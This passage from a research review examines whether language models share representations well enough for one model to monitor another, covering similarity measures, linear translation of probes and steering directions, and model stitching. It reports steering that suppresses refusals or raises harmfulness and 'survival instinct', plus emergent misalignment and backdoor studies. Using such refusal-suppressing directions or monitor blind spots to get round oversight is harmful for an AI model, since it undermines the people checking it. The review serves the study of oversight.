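| BLOOMZ, 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 |

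The trend remained after calibration in Pythia, where the raw score grew faster than the threshold. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either the middle or the last, calibration did not change the trend's direction in any model family. Debiased CKA, whose chance level is always zero, also gave nearly the same trend with and without calibration. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

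That seems right, although their evidence has gaps. They tested only three sizes of LLaMA-1 and three of OpenLLaMA, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. They also expected the LLaMA-1 trend to keep its direction if they calibrated each pair of layers before taking the maximum, but it reversed again, to −0.88, so the order of the two steps is not the whole explanation.

Preprocessing, which comes before any calibration, can matter even more. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activation values before comparing models. With clipping, and with the average shuffled score subtracted, the BLOOMZ trends halfway through the model were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors to equal length, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The treatment of a few outliers can therefore determine whether larger models appear to converge with vision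 models or diverge from them, even under the neighbour score, which is less prone to chance similarity.

Measured agreement also depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke et al., 2026) found that neighbour agreement between vision and language models falls sharply on larger test sets. When Shi and colleagues went from 256 to 16,384 images and kept ten neighbours for each, the median score fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. In a larger set, an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it, so the models have to agree on finer distinctions to get the same score. The score stayed nearly constant when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the set.

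Agreement between Pythia-410M models that differed only in their random seed hardly fell on larger sets, even when the number of neighbours stayed at ten. These models agree on fine distinctions, whereas vision and language models agree mainly on coarse ones. Two language models from different families probably fall somewhere in between, but most of the evidence in this dispute does not cover such pairs.

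### What exactly do the models share?

The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA does neither, and either difference could explain why the neighbour score's trend survives calibration. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate the two explanations with a measure that is global but also ignores exact distances. It builds each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, and measures the share of links that two models' trees have in common. This share also grew with capability after calibration, and across 204 pairs of models it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score.

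They then multiplied each shared link by a weight for how well the two models agree on its length,

exp(−|ln d_X − ln d_Y| / t),

where d_X and d_Y are the rescaled lengths and a smaller t is stricter. A 10% disagreement leaves 91% of the weight at t = 1, 39% at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01. The neighbour score kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value at these settings, and the tree score kept 83%, 35% and 5%. Some loss is inevitable with such a weight. The more informative result is that the growth with model size flattened as well. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

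The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links make up about 88% of the links shared by two models' trees. Tree overlap therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance, but there was no established trend with model size.

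Shi and colleagues also tested whether the distances between items have the same order in vision and language models and differ only in scale. If so, an increasing function would convert one model's distances into the other's. The best such function explained almost nothing beyond what a straight line did (a median of about 0.1% of the mismatch or less). Vision and language models therefore differ in which items are far apart, and rescaling the distances does not remove that difference.

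Bangachev and colleagues offer an explanation for why neighbours might agree when distances do not. They suppose that a model represents an item X as

f(X) = A (Z ⊙ M) + noise.

Z is a list of zeros and ones that records which attributes the item has, and it is the same for every model. M is the weight the model gives each attribute, and the symbol ⊙ multiplies Z and M entry by entry. A turns attributes into directions in the model's activations. If the directions are nearly perpendicular and the weights are the same for both items, the dot product of two items is roughly the sum of the squared weights of their shared attributes.

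If items have four attributes each and a model weights every attribute at 0.5, the dot product of two items is 0.75 if they share three attributes and 0.25 if they share one. In a model with weights of 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, it is 0.96 if they share the first three and 0.16 if they share only the second. Both models rank these pairs the same way, but the distances differ. Sufficiently uneven weights can also change which items are neighbours. In the second model, items that share only the first attribute have a dot product of 0.64, higher than the 0.36 for items that share only the other three.

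To test the idea, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The features usually agreed better across models than the original activations did, especially between text and images. Agreement was also lower for rarer words. Between language models and text-embedding models, it fell roughly in proportion to 1/√f, where f is the word's frequency. The error of an estimate depends on the number of samples in the same way, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the error. The pattern held when they used only words that are a single token in every model, and when they used only one part of speech. Their largest models had 4 billion parameters, so whether the effect persists in much larger models is unknown.

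*A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) also links how similarly a model represents translations of the same sentence to how much data the model has seen. In the paper's model of language, all languages share the upper levels of grammar, while each has its own lower levels.

The similarities between the models may come more from which words appear together than from what the words mean. Cárdenas Piepereit found that words on related topics clustered reliably in three of four models, but true synonyms clustered reliably in only one.

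### Before and after the decision

A monitor usually needs information about both the target's input and what the target is about to do. Usama and Chang (2026) report in *Convergence Without Understanding* that models are much less alike in how they represent the second. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 14 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and used two models of about 70 billion to check one finding at a larger scale. For each model, they found the first layer at which a probe could predict better than chance whether the answer would be correct. They called the layers up to that point pre-decision and the rest post-decision. Average CKA across the 91 pairs of models was 0.875 in the pre-decision layers and 0.274 in the post-decision layers, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 pairs.

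These numbers do not establish the gap, though it may be real. The dividing line marks where information about correctness becomes readable, which may not be where the model's answer is determined. The CKA is raw, so it can fall sharply when a few directions dominate the late layers, even if the other directions still match. Usama and Chang also report a CKA of 0.917 for "deep layers", which is hard to reconcile with 0.274.

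In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) found the opposite pattern in 23 language models from five families. For each of 1,456 words, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, then compared how the models arrange these directions relative to one another. Across 207 pairs of models from different families, similarity (debiased CKA) rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 near the end, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. The models' ordinary activations for the same words scored 0.76 near the end, or 0.88 with extreme values clipped. Similarity between families also grew with model size, but only up to about a billion parameters.

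Both results can be true. Murphy and Brostow compare the models' vocabularies, while Usama and Chang compare what the models do with particular problems. Two models can arrange "yes" and "no" the same way and still give different answers to a question. A monitor might then be able to read the target's answer from its late layers, even though the monitor would have answered differently.

Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on hard problems (solved by at most four of the 14 models) than on easy ones (solved by at least ten). CKA was 0.897 on the hard problems and 0.830 on the easy ones, and neighbour overlap was also higher on the hard ones. Mathematics was an exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Outside mathematics, similarity may be highest where the models are least reliable. Usama and Chang suggest that attention spreads more evenly over the text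 on hard problems, which makes the models' activations less distinctive.

In another test, they removed from each model's activations the component that best predicted whether its answer was correct. This changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a follow-up on problems that most models solved. A monitor that read this component accurately would provide some information about the target's reliability but little about what produced the answer.

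### What an untrained baseline shows

Untrained copies of Usama and Chang's models, with random weights, were more alike than the trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 compared with 0.612. Chance inflation could account for much of the 0.864, since random noise with a width of 4,096 would score about 0.84 on 800 problems. But it cannot account for the neighbour overlap, which was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, because the overlap expected by chance is only about 0.01. A likely reason is that attention in an untrained model spreads almost evenly over the text, so the last activation is close to an average of the words' random vectors. Problems that share many words would then have similar activations in any such model.

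A raw score of 0.6 or even 0.8 is therefore not evidence by itself that two models have learned the same concepts. Usama and Chang conclude that training drives models apart, and that the remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and shared data. The untrained baseline does not show this, because training may replace a similarity based on common words with one based on meaning, and the second could be entirely learned even if its score is lower. For the same reason, subtracting the untrained score from the trained one makes no sense. The result also varies between studies, as Cárdenas Piepereit found higher neighbour scores for a trained pair than for an untrained one. Similar untrained models also do not make useful monitors for each other, because their activations contain little to read beyond the words of the input.

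### Predictions for reading across families

None of these studies had one language model interpret another's activations. Their results only suggest predictions about a monitor from a different family, which can be tested against the evidence on translations, probes and verbalizers.

If Huh et al. are right, using a monitor from a different family than its target should be less of a disadvantage as models improve, and a monitor's capability should eventually matter more than its family. If Gröger et al. are right, neighbour scores should be better than CKA at predicting how well a monitor reads its target. The results of You et al. also support this prediction, since they suggest that any score that depends on exact distances will miss much of what models share.

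Shi and colleagues' work suggests that the advantage of neighbour scores could disappear with debiased CKA or a layer fixed in advance, and that a monitor can read a target well despite a low CKA. They studied a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Two training runs can reach equally good solutions that differ by an invertible linear map, which stretches some directions and shrinks others. With ordinary gradient descent, none of 500 pairs of runs came within 0.01 of a CKA of 1, even in the limit of infinite data, although a linear map would completely undo the difference between them. If language models differ in this way, CKA will underestimate how well a monitor with a trained adapter can read its target.

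Usama and Chang's results predict that a monitor will read input content, such as the topic and the facts mentioned, more easily than decisions in the late layers. Murphy and Brostow's results predict that late layers will be at least as readable when the monitor is asked for the target's next word. Reading the same target at several depths, and scoring input content and the upcoming answer separately, would help decide between these predictions.

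Bangachev and colleagues' results imply that a monitor will be worse at reading rare concepts than common ones, even when its average similarity to the target model is high. A similarity score computed on ordinary text would therefore be least reliable for the unusual plans and behaviour that a monitor most needs to catch.

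## Can a linear map carry concepts from one model's activations to another's?

A linear translation is a matrix, usually with an offset, that turns one model's activations into estimates of another's. An overseer who has found a direction for truthfulness in model A could translate that direction and use it to look for truthfulness in model B, without collecting labelled examples from B.

### Fitting a translation

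To fit a translation, a researcher picks a layer in each model, runs both models on the same texts and stores the paired activations h_A and h_B. The matrix M and the offset b are the values that minimize

Σ ‖h_B − M h_A − b‖² + α‖M‖²,

where the sum runs over the pairs. The first term is the translation error. The second, a ridge penalty, keeps the entries of M small. Without it, the fit has the same weakness as CCA: when there are fewer pairs than A's activations have entries, it can be perfect even if B's activations are random numbers. The researcher therefore chooses α, and judges the result, on texts that the fit did not use. The usual measure is R², which on new texts turns negative if the translation does worse than always guessing B's average activation.

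In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) fitted translations between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B using 12,800 pieces of Wikipedia text. On held-out text of the same kind, R² ranged from 0.48 (Gemma to Llama) to 0.70 (Llama to Gemma). A symmetric index such as CKA cannot capture this difference between directions. On texts about the concepts they wanted to carry, R² was only 0.13 to 0.47. Translations can fail completely on unfamiliar material. In *Thinking in Different Spaces*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) fitted translations on questions about common misconceptions and applied them to school arithmetic. The mean R² was −3.83, far below the −0.22 they got by fitting on shuffled arithmetic pairs.

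The researcher also has to decide which layers to pair. Sadeghi and Becker paired layers at the same relative depth, about 44% of the way through each model. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the most similar layer in the larger model, as measured by SVCCA. For the Gemma 2 models this was almost the same as matching depth, pairing layer 20 of 26 with layer 33 of 42, but for Pythia it paired layer 3 of 6 with layer 4 of 12. This method uses similarity to predict which layers will translate well, but the paper doesn't report results for other layer pairs, so there is no evidence that choosing layers by SVCCA works better than matching depth.

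### When the tokenizers differ

If two models share a tokenizer, each produces one activation for every token, so their activations can be paired token by token. With different tokenizers, "unhappiness" might be two tokens in one model and three in the other. Pairing by position would then match activations from different stretches of text, and the error would grow with every further mismatch. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) restrict their hypothesis to models that share a tokenizer and training data, and name tokenization as a major obstacle to extending it.

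Researchers usually avoid this problem by keeping only the last token of each text, when both models have read all the same words. This leaves far less data to fit on. Chen and colleagues, who worked within model families, could use up to 92 million token pairs, while Sadeghi and Becker had one pair for each of their 12,800 texts. The data also includes no activations from partway through a text, except where the researchers cut the text short, as Sadeghi and Becker did with half of theirs.

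### Why probes and steering directions travel differently

A probe with direction w scores an activation h by w·h. A steering direction v is a displacement added to h to push the model towards a concept. Sadeghi and Becker show that probes and steering directions need different rules for mapping between models.

If A's activation moves from h_A to h_A + v, its translation moves by

M(h_A + v) + b − (M h_A + b) = Mv.

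The forward map M therefore carries a steering direction, and the offset cancels. A probe from A needs an activation of A to score, but at the time of use only B's activation is available. Let N and c be the matrix and offset that predict A's activations from B's. Then

w·h_A ≈ w·(N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw)·h_B + w·c.

The probe for B is Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is the transpose of the reverse map. The constant w·c shifts all scores equally, so it does not change their order.

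Suppose B stores the same two numbers as A but multiplies the first by 10. The probe (1, 1) in A must then become (0.1, 1) in B to give the same scores. Applying the forward map to the original probe would instead give (10, 1), which weights the first number 100 times too heavily. The two rules agree only when the map is a rotation or reflection, with or without uniform scaling.

Even within one model, the best probe is rarely the best steering direction. A common steering direction is the mean difference, the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. A good probe also has to discount directions in which activations vary for unrelated reasons. Sadeghi and Becker's probes have the form

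w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ · (mean difference),

where Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class and a larger λ brings w closer to the mean difference. They measured probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen text containing the concept above one that lacks it. In Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness had an AUROC of 0.60, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance, against 0.97 for the best probe. Adding it to Gemma's activations still changed the model's preference between true and false answers.

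### Transfer within a family

Chen and colleagues fitted translations between the smaller and larger members of three pairs: Pythia 70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To measure how much the translations lost, they fed translated activations from the smaller model into the later layers of the larger one. Prediction error exceeded the larger model's own by 11% for GPT-2, 27% for Pythia and 39% for Gemma. The combined Gemma model had a loss of 3.28, worse than the 2B model's 2.52. Translating the 2B model's activations into the 9B model's space and back lost almost nothing, but that is weak evidence of shared concepts, because a wider space can store any narrower vector.

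They also transferred whole dictionaries of features from sparse autoencoders, using the reverse map for the directions that detect features and the forward map for the directions that write them. The share of variance that the dictionary missed rose from 21% in Gemma 2B to 42% in Gemma 9B, and from 17% to 52% between the Pythia models. Part of the loss is unavoidable in the Gemma pair because the 2B model has a width of 2,304 and the 9B model 3,584, so a linear map can't reach at least 1,280 of the larger model's dimensions. Starting further training from the transferred dictionary still saved 30% to 50% of the compute in the Pythia pair.

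Some features transferred much better than others. Chen and colleagues rewrote sentences to keep their structure but change their meaning, and called a feature structural if it responded to every version and semantic otherwise. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, but semantic ones tended to transfer either well or badly. A good average is therefore weak evidence that any particular concept an overseer cares about transferred well.

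Their experiment on steering Gemma into other languages had similarly uneven results. Averaged over 20 languages, the 2B model produced the intended language in 54% of responses when steered with its own directions, and in 29% when steered with directions mapped from the 9B model. The rate fell from 81% to 79% for German, but from 72% to 6% for Hungarian and from 50% to 0% for Latvian. Directions transferred better for languages that were more common in a sample of web text. This fits the earlier prediction, based on Bangachev and colleagues' work, that rare concepts are harder to read across models. The cause could equally be the map itself, which Chen and colleagues fitted on web text that contains little Latvian.

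When translating the other way, the 9B model's own directions succeeded 32% of the time on average and translated ones 22%. For French, however, the translated direction succeeded 69% of the time and the model's own only 9%, so a model's own direction does not always set an upper limit on how well a translated one works. Steering towards formatting instructions in the chat versions of the models transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because their training text did not contain the markers that separate turns in a conversation, which is a reason to include such markers when fitting a translation for monitoring a chat model.

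Bello and colleagues fitted a map on ten million tokens and used it to translate directions between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. A translated direction for suppressing refusals had about the same effect as the receiving model's own, both from 2B to 9B and from 9B to 2B, although each point in that comparison averages only 15 responses. Their formula adds the map's offset to the translated direction. By the derivation above, the offset should cancel, so their formula added the same extra vector to every concept they translated.

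Their other piece of evidence is weaker than it looks. They fitted a linear map between two feature dictionaries, one per model, of 16,384 vectors each. The error was about 114, much smaller than the error for random matrices. If the dictionary vectors have length 1, as is usual, the 2B dictionary has a Frobenius norm of √16,384 = 128. Regression on 3,584 unrelated columns would then leave an error of 128 × √(1 − 3,584/16,384), or about 113. The reported error is therefore about what chance would produce, and the random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger.

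*Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) has a similar problem. It translates a direction for harmfulness from Qwen2-0.5B to Qwen2-7B. With the translated direction, the 7B model gave harmful responses 88% of the time, the same as with its own direction. In the 0.5B model, the original direction never exceeded 54%. But the paper fits the map, without a ridge penalty, on the same texts that define the concept. If there are fewer texts than dimensions in the source model's activations, least squares can send each text's activation exactly to the receiving model's activation for that text. Any linear combination of the source activations then maps to the same combination of the receiving model's activations, whatever the source model has learned. Shuffling how the two models' activations are paired,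 within the harmful and harmless groups, before fitting would test for this, because a direction based on group averages would still transfer even though the texts no longer matched.

### Transfer between families

Huang and colleagues also carried directions for 11 concepts between Llama-2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The translated directions steered about as well as the receiving model's own. For survival instinct, for example, Llama 2 gave the relevant answers an average probability of 34% without steering, 60.00% with its own direction, 59.95% with Qwen2's and 59.97% with Llama 3.1's. We would expect such close agreement if the map had memorized the texts. Replacing the fitted matrix with a random one gave probabilities near 50%, which shows that not just any map would work but doesn't rule out memorization.

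They got more informative results by fitting the map on texts about a different concept. Steering with the translated harmfulness direction then produced harmful responses 32% to 94% of the time across the six ordered pairs, compared with 0% to 4% without steering and 88% to 100% with the models' own directions. Fear hardly transferred to Llama 2, whose responses scored 5.6 on a ten-point scale with either translated direction, 5.7 without steering and 7.3 with its own direction. Concepts can transfer between model families, but much less reliably than the main results suggest.

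*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) mainly uses a nonlinear autoencoder to translate activations. One of its tasks is backdoor removal, which means stopping a hidden trigger from switching a model to bad behaviour. According to Bello and colleagues, its results for linear maps were mixed or negative, and it too fitted the translation on the data that defined the steering directions.

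Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fitting on neutral text with no concept labels. They also compared steering directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could score higher merely because it was applied more strongly. The table shows the share of the receiving model's own performance that remained after transfer. Performance is measured as AUROC above 0.5 for probes, and the baseline for steering is the effect of the model's own mean difference. R² measures how well the forward map fits neutral text.

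| From → to | R² | Truthfulness: probe | Truthfulness: steering | Sentiment: probe | Sentiment: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.56 | 81% | 64% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.70 | 89% | 44% | 86% | 72% |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.50 | 83% | 54% | 91% | 65% |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.69 | 88% | 53% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.48 | 91% | 62% | 91% | 70% |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.53 | 89% | 69% | 91% | 81% |

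Probes kept more of their performance than steering directions did in 11 of the 12 cases, which is encouraging for monitoring because a monitor needs to read a concept, not change it. The comparison somewhat favors probes because AUROC cannot exceed 1, and near that limit a large loss of separation lowers it only slightly. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the distance between the two classes in standard deviations, probes kept 65% to 79% of it and kept more than steering directions in nine cases. Part of the steering loss may also come from the maps, which fitted the concept texts poorly. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds the researchers set in advance.

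Probes carried into Gemma with the correct rule kept 86% to 91% of their above-chance score, compared with −10% to 17% with the forward map. For steering, the forward map did better in all 12 cases. A rotation fitted on the same neutral text carried probes about as well as the unrestricted map in ten cases, but did clearly worse for sentiment into Gemma.

R² was a poor guide to how well steering would transfer. Across the six ordered pairs, Kendall's tau between R² and the share of the steering effect that survived is −0.47 for truthfulness and 0.27 for sentiment. With only three models, neither value means much, but there is no sign that R² predicts transfer. The angle between directions can also be misleading. The sentiment directions translated into Gemma had 70% and 72% of the effect of Gemma's own mean difference, although their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02.

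Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, studied emergent misalignment, which is closer to what an overseer would look for. A model with emergent misalignment behaves badly on unrelated subjects after fine-tuning on a narrow task. Syed fine-tuned four small models (Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Ministral-3-3B and Gemma-2-2B) on insecure code, then counted how many of 115 prompts led to unrequested code. Each model's misalignment direction is its average activation after fine-tuning minus its average before. Subtracting a model's own direction lowered the count by 21 to 51. Subtracting a direction translated from another model lowered it by 13 to 46 in six of the 12 ordered pairs and had almost no effect in the other six.

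These reductions are not evidence that the concept itself transferred, because in all six successful pairs a random direction of the same length achieved at least half the reduction. Random controls for the models' own directions did almost nothing in Qwen, Llama and Ministral, while in Gemma the result depended on the random seed. Length may explain this difference. The direction translated from Gemma lowered Qwen's count by 43, compared with 38 for Qwen's own direction, and random directions of the translated direction's length also lowered the count. If the translated direction was much longer than Qwen's own, it may have disrupted the model. Sadeghi and Becker guard against this by holding the side effect fixed.

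As probes, the translated directions separated misaligned from ordinary activations with 72% to 93% accuracy in 11 of the 12 pairs, but Qwen to Gemma reached only 23%. All three pairs into Gemma had extremely wide confidence intervals, such as 8% to 97% for Llama to Gemma. Syed used the forward map for probing as well as steering, and Sadeghi and Becker's probes also failed when they used the forward map to translate them into a newer Gemma. Using the forward map for probes, which is the wrong rule, may therefore be part of the problem. Probe accuracy also did not predict the effect on behaviour. Llama's direction reached 80% accuracy in Ministral but changed nothing there, while Qwen's reached 77% in Llama and lowered the count by 46.

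Syed fitted and tested the maps on the same 115 prompts, which is very little data. Syed also reports that fine-tuning Qwen on secure code, as a control, produced a direction with an effect size of exactly zero, and takes this to show that the other directions reflect the insecure content. But a direction computed as the difference between two averages always separates them unless the difference is zero. The result therefore implies that this fine-tuning left Qwen's average activation unchanged, which would be surprising after a full round of training.

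### A bound on how far two interpretations can differ

Two models might share a good linear translation and still solve a task in different ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, prove how far apart the two ways can be. An interpretation, in their terms, is a high-level description of the algorithm a model uses for a task, and its implementations are all the networks that carry out that algorithm. The distance d_interp between two interpretations is the furthest that any implementation of one lies from the nearest implementation of the other. The distance d_repr is the error that remains after fitting linear maps between the two models' activations in both directions. The theorem places d_interp between two limits:

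(d_repr − e₁ − e₂ − D) / (L + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + 2ω + d_repr + e₁ + e₂ + D.

Each κ is the greatest distance between two implementations of the same interpretation. It is large when the description is vague, because many different networks then fit it. Each e is the error in predicting a model's output linearly from each layer's activations, and the activations from the output. The remaining terms come from four assumptions:

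- A small change in a model's mechanism changes its activations by at most L times as much.
- The two models' outputs on the task differ by at most D.
- The distance between implementations depends only on a fixed set of observable components.
- A function of the activations recovers those components with an error of at most ω, and the recovered versions differ between the two models by no more than d_repr.

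The upper limit also requires that some network with the first model's architecture can carry out the second model's algorithm, with activations that meet the same standard as the first model's.

A forecast has to put pairs of models in the right order at least most of the time, and a bound of this kind can't ensure that because it only limits the possible values without showing which are likely. Suppose κ₁ and κ₂ are 1, ω is 0, and e₁, e₂ and D add up to 0.5. A pair with a d_repr of 0.1 then has a d_interp of at most 2.6, and a pair with a d_repr of 0.4 has one of at most 2.9. The lower limit is below zero for both, so it adds no constraint. The true distances could be 2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second, the reverse of the order the linear errors suggest.

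The terms are also hard to measure in a large language model, and e is likely to be large where a monitor is most useful. If a layer holds information that never reaches the output, nobody can predict its activations accurately from the output. And d_interp compares algorithms for a single task, so it doesn't measure how well one model reads another.

Sun and Toneva found some support for the link between similarity and algorithms. They made variants of each model by changing only parts that do not affect the task. Their score, congruity, is high when representational similarity does not distinguish a model's own variants from the other model. On sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 models use one mechanism and Pythia models another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92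 within the two families and 0.13 between them. The gap could reflect family instead of mechanism, because the two coincide here.

Sun and Toneva avoided that confusion in a test on small transformers. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 once, and built 100 networks for each algorithm, with varying architectures. Four of the algorithms sort the list and two count duplicates. Networks that used different sorting algorithms had an average similarity score (congruity) of 0.43 with each other, but only 0.01 with networks that counted. Researchers can therefore use similarity to detect a shared algorithm when they can generate many variants of each model. An overseer would first have to find the parts of the target model that matter for the task, which is much of the work that a quick similarity score should save.

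## Does a model that accepts another's translated state make use of it?

A translation can predict another model's activations well and still be useless to that model, because the errors may be in the part that later layers use. Stitching directly tests whether the model can use the translation. The researcher runs a text through the early layers of one model (the sender), translates the resulting activations, and runs the late layers of another model (the receiver) on the result. In monitoring, the sender would be the target and the receiver the monitor.

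If f≤i stands for the sender's layers up to layer i, T for the translation and g>j for the receiver's layers after layer j, the combined model computes

h(x) = g>j(T(f≤i(x))).

A stitched model's penalty is its loss minus the loss of either the sender or the receiver, and both comparisons matter. For Chen and colleagues' combined Gemma model, the penalty was roughly 0.9 relative to the 9B receiver, so the translation lost something the receiver needed. The penalty was also 0.76 relative to the 2B sender, so the receiver's late layers did not make up for the damage. Studies of image classifiers usually report accuracy relative to the receiver instead, as Csiszárik and colleagues did in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021).

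### Matching activations or matching answers

Csiszárik and colleagues also distinguished two ways to train T with both models frozen. Direct matching minimizes the distance between the translated activation and the receiver's own, E‖T(f≤i(x)) − g≤j(x)‖, much like the regressions used to carry concepts between models. Task loss matching minimizes the error of the combined model's final output, E ℓ(h(x), y), where y is either the correct answer or the receiver's usual output. Direct matching penalizes errors even in directions that the later layers ignore. Task loss matching does not, but any translation that produces the right outputs gets a low loss.

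That freedom allows a shortcut. An affine map (a matrix plus an offset) can send ten points to any other ten points, provided the original points span nine dimensions. If a sender sorts images into ten tight clusters, training can therefore move each cluster to a place where the receiver gives the required label, regardless of what the clusters were based on.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested an extreme case in which the receiver classified grey handwritten digits and the sender had been trained only on plain patches of colour, with one colour per class. They trained and tested the translation on the patches, which contain no digits. The combined model was 100% accurate, compared with 99.0% for the receiver on real digits. In another experiment, they replaced the sender with random vectors in ten noisy clusters, and the translation still worked.

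Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a more basic check in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. They trained ten copies each of two image classifiers, a ResNet with eight blocks and a vision transformer with 12. The table shows how often each measure rated a layer as most similar to itself, and how often it identified the corresponding layer in another copy. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time for the ResNet and 8.3% for the transformer.

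| Measure | Itself: ResNet | Itself: transformer | Other copy: ResNet | Other copy: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 64% | 24% | 35% | 10% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66% | 12% |
| Direct matching, by distance | 100% | 100% | 93% | 25% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96% | 35% |

With task loss matching, a layer often scored as more similar to another layer than to itself. Hernandez and colleagues had already noticed in *Model Stitching* (2022) that very distant layers could be stitched with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity found out why by training detectors to tell translated activations from the receiver's ordinary ones. After task loss matching, the detectors could usually separate the two almost perfectly, even when the combined model was very accurate. The translation had produced unusual activations that happened to trigger the right answers.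 After direct matching, the activations also looked ordinary whenever the combined model did well.

They also tested whether each measure tracks probe accuracy, which is closer to what a monitor needs. They degraded layers by removing dimensions and compared the measured dissimilarity with the change in probe accuracy. Kendall's tau was between 0.67 and 0.81 for direct matching by accuracy, and between 0.49 and 0.78 for CKA. Direct matching may therefore be the better predictor, although the test used only image classifiers.

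The shortcut is harder to use in language modelling, because the possible next tokens far outnumber the dimensions of an activation. But it is available again when a test has only a few possible answers, such as the four letters of a multiple-choice question or a monitor's labels "deceptive" and "honest".

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) propose one of several repairs in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. They start from random noise and search for an image that the sender represents almost identically to a real one. They then fit the translation on these artificial images and test it on real ones. If the receiver depends on features that the sender ignores, it will respond differently to the artificial images than to the real ones, and the score will fall. This would be harder with language models, because text cannot be adjusted in small steps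 as pixels can.

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, objects that a stitch runs in only one direction and can use parts of the sender's activations that don't affect the sender's behaviour. Grant's method learns a rotation for each model and swaps only the part of the activations that affects behaviour, in both directions. This suits a test of whether two models work alike. A monitor, however, may need to read information in the target's activations that doesn't affect the target's behaviour, which is acceptable as long as the monitor does not present that information as the cause of the behaviour.

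There is also a theoretical reason to expect similarity to predict stitching. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA, bounds the error after stitching. Such a bound can guarantee that similar models will stitch well, but dissimilar models may stitch well too. The paper also suggests stitching from an untrained network to measure how much the translation learns by itself, a control that would have exposed the problem with the random clusters.

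### At what depth can another model take over?

In *Ventriloquist LLMs*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) translated the sender's final activation and passed it directly to the receiver's output head, the final matrix that produces the token scores, so none of the receiver's other layers ran. To fit the translation map, they paired tokens by where each one ends in the text, which let them use every token even when the tokenizers differed.

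On 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70% by itself and 68% through the output head of Llama-3-8B. In the other direction, Llama scored 58% by itself and 48% through Qwen's head. Gorbett and Jana conclude that transfer works much better from stronger models to weaker ones. Much of this asymmetry is to be expected because the sender does nearly all the computation. The five transfers from stronger to weaker models kept 84% to 100% of the sender's own accuracy, and the five in the other direction kept 67% to 95%.

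The combined models also answered open-ended requests, and two AI judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. Across 23 pairs of models with at least 4 billion parameters, the scores correlated at 0.898 with the match rate, the share of positions at which both tokenizers produce the same token. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.47 through the head of Llama-3-8B (match rate 0.925) but 1.13 through the head of Mistral-7B (match rate 0.151). Even the good combinations scored well below large models working alone, which scored 6.5 to 7.1.

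Computing the match rate does not require running either model, so a similarity score is worth the effort only if it beats the match rate. But the match rate is symmetric, so it cannot explain why Mistral-Nemo scored 4.13 through the head of Qwen2.5-14B while the reverse combination scored 1.86. A small sender, Llama-3.2-1B, also failed despite a perfect match, scoring only 1.83 through the head of Llama-3-8B.

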